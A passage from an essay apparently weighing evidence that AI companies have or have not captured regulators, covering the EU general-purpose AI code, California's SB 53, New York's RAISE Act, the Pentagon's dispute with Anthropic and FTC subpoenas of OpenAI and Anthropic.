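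The Act itself might also explain the change to fundamental rights, because it limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models. A weak model can discriminate as easily as a powerful one, so a careful lawyer might have put discrimination on the optional list without hearing from any company. Establishing the cause would require matching particular changes to companies' requests and checking whether the experts rejected similar requests from others.

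Some companies did not get what they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires companies to write a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in most cases, let outside experts evaluate their models. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August.

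If the companies did influence the code, weak capture describes the result best, because the public is still better off with the code than without it. Later that year the Commission moved closer to the industry's position. In October its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for deregulation, and in November it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission adopted the industry's call for "simplification" uncritically. The Commission cited European competitiveness and technical standards that were not ready. Critics need to show that the companies' lobbying mattered more than those reasons.

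### When governments act against the companies

In 2025 California passed SB 53 despite objections from a group representing Google, and New York passed the RAISE Act despite objections from groups with ties to Google and Meta. Since an industry that had captured its regulators should rarely lose, these laws are strong evidence that the industry does not control state legislatures.

They are weaker evidence that it has no influence there. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she negotiated changes that made it much more like California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The changes could be weak capture, since technology companies had lobbied against the original bill. They could also be an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state laws, though the lower fines make that explanation less convincing.

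The federal government has sometimes treated AI companies harshly. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department suspended the company's Fable 5 model. Sacks had accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, but neither action fits the idea that it had succeeded.

Capture by another company is still possible. Carpenter and Moss note that companies able to capture a regulator can use the state's power against their competitors, and OpenAI gained a Pentagon agreement during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon's action would be capture only if a competitor had deliberately brought it about, not merely benefited from it. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use explains the dispute without a competitor's involvement.

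The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is harder to explain as a favor to any leading AI company. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

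An investigation can end without a penalty, so the subpoenas show only that the commission is willing to ask questions. If it imposes penalties or orders that the companies oppose, that will be strong evidence against capture. If it closes the case quietly, the industry may even benefit. In his 1892 letter, Olney told the railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission was useful because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal".
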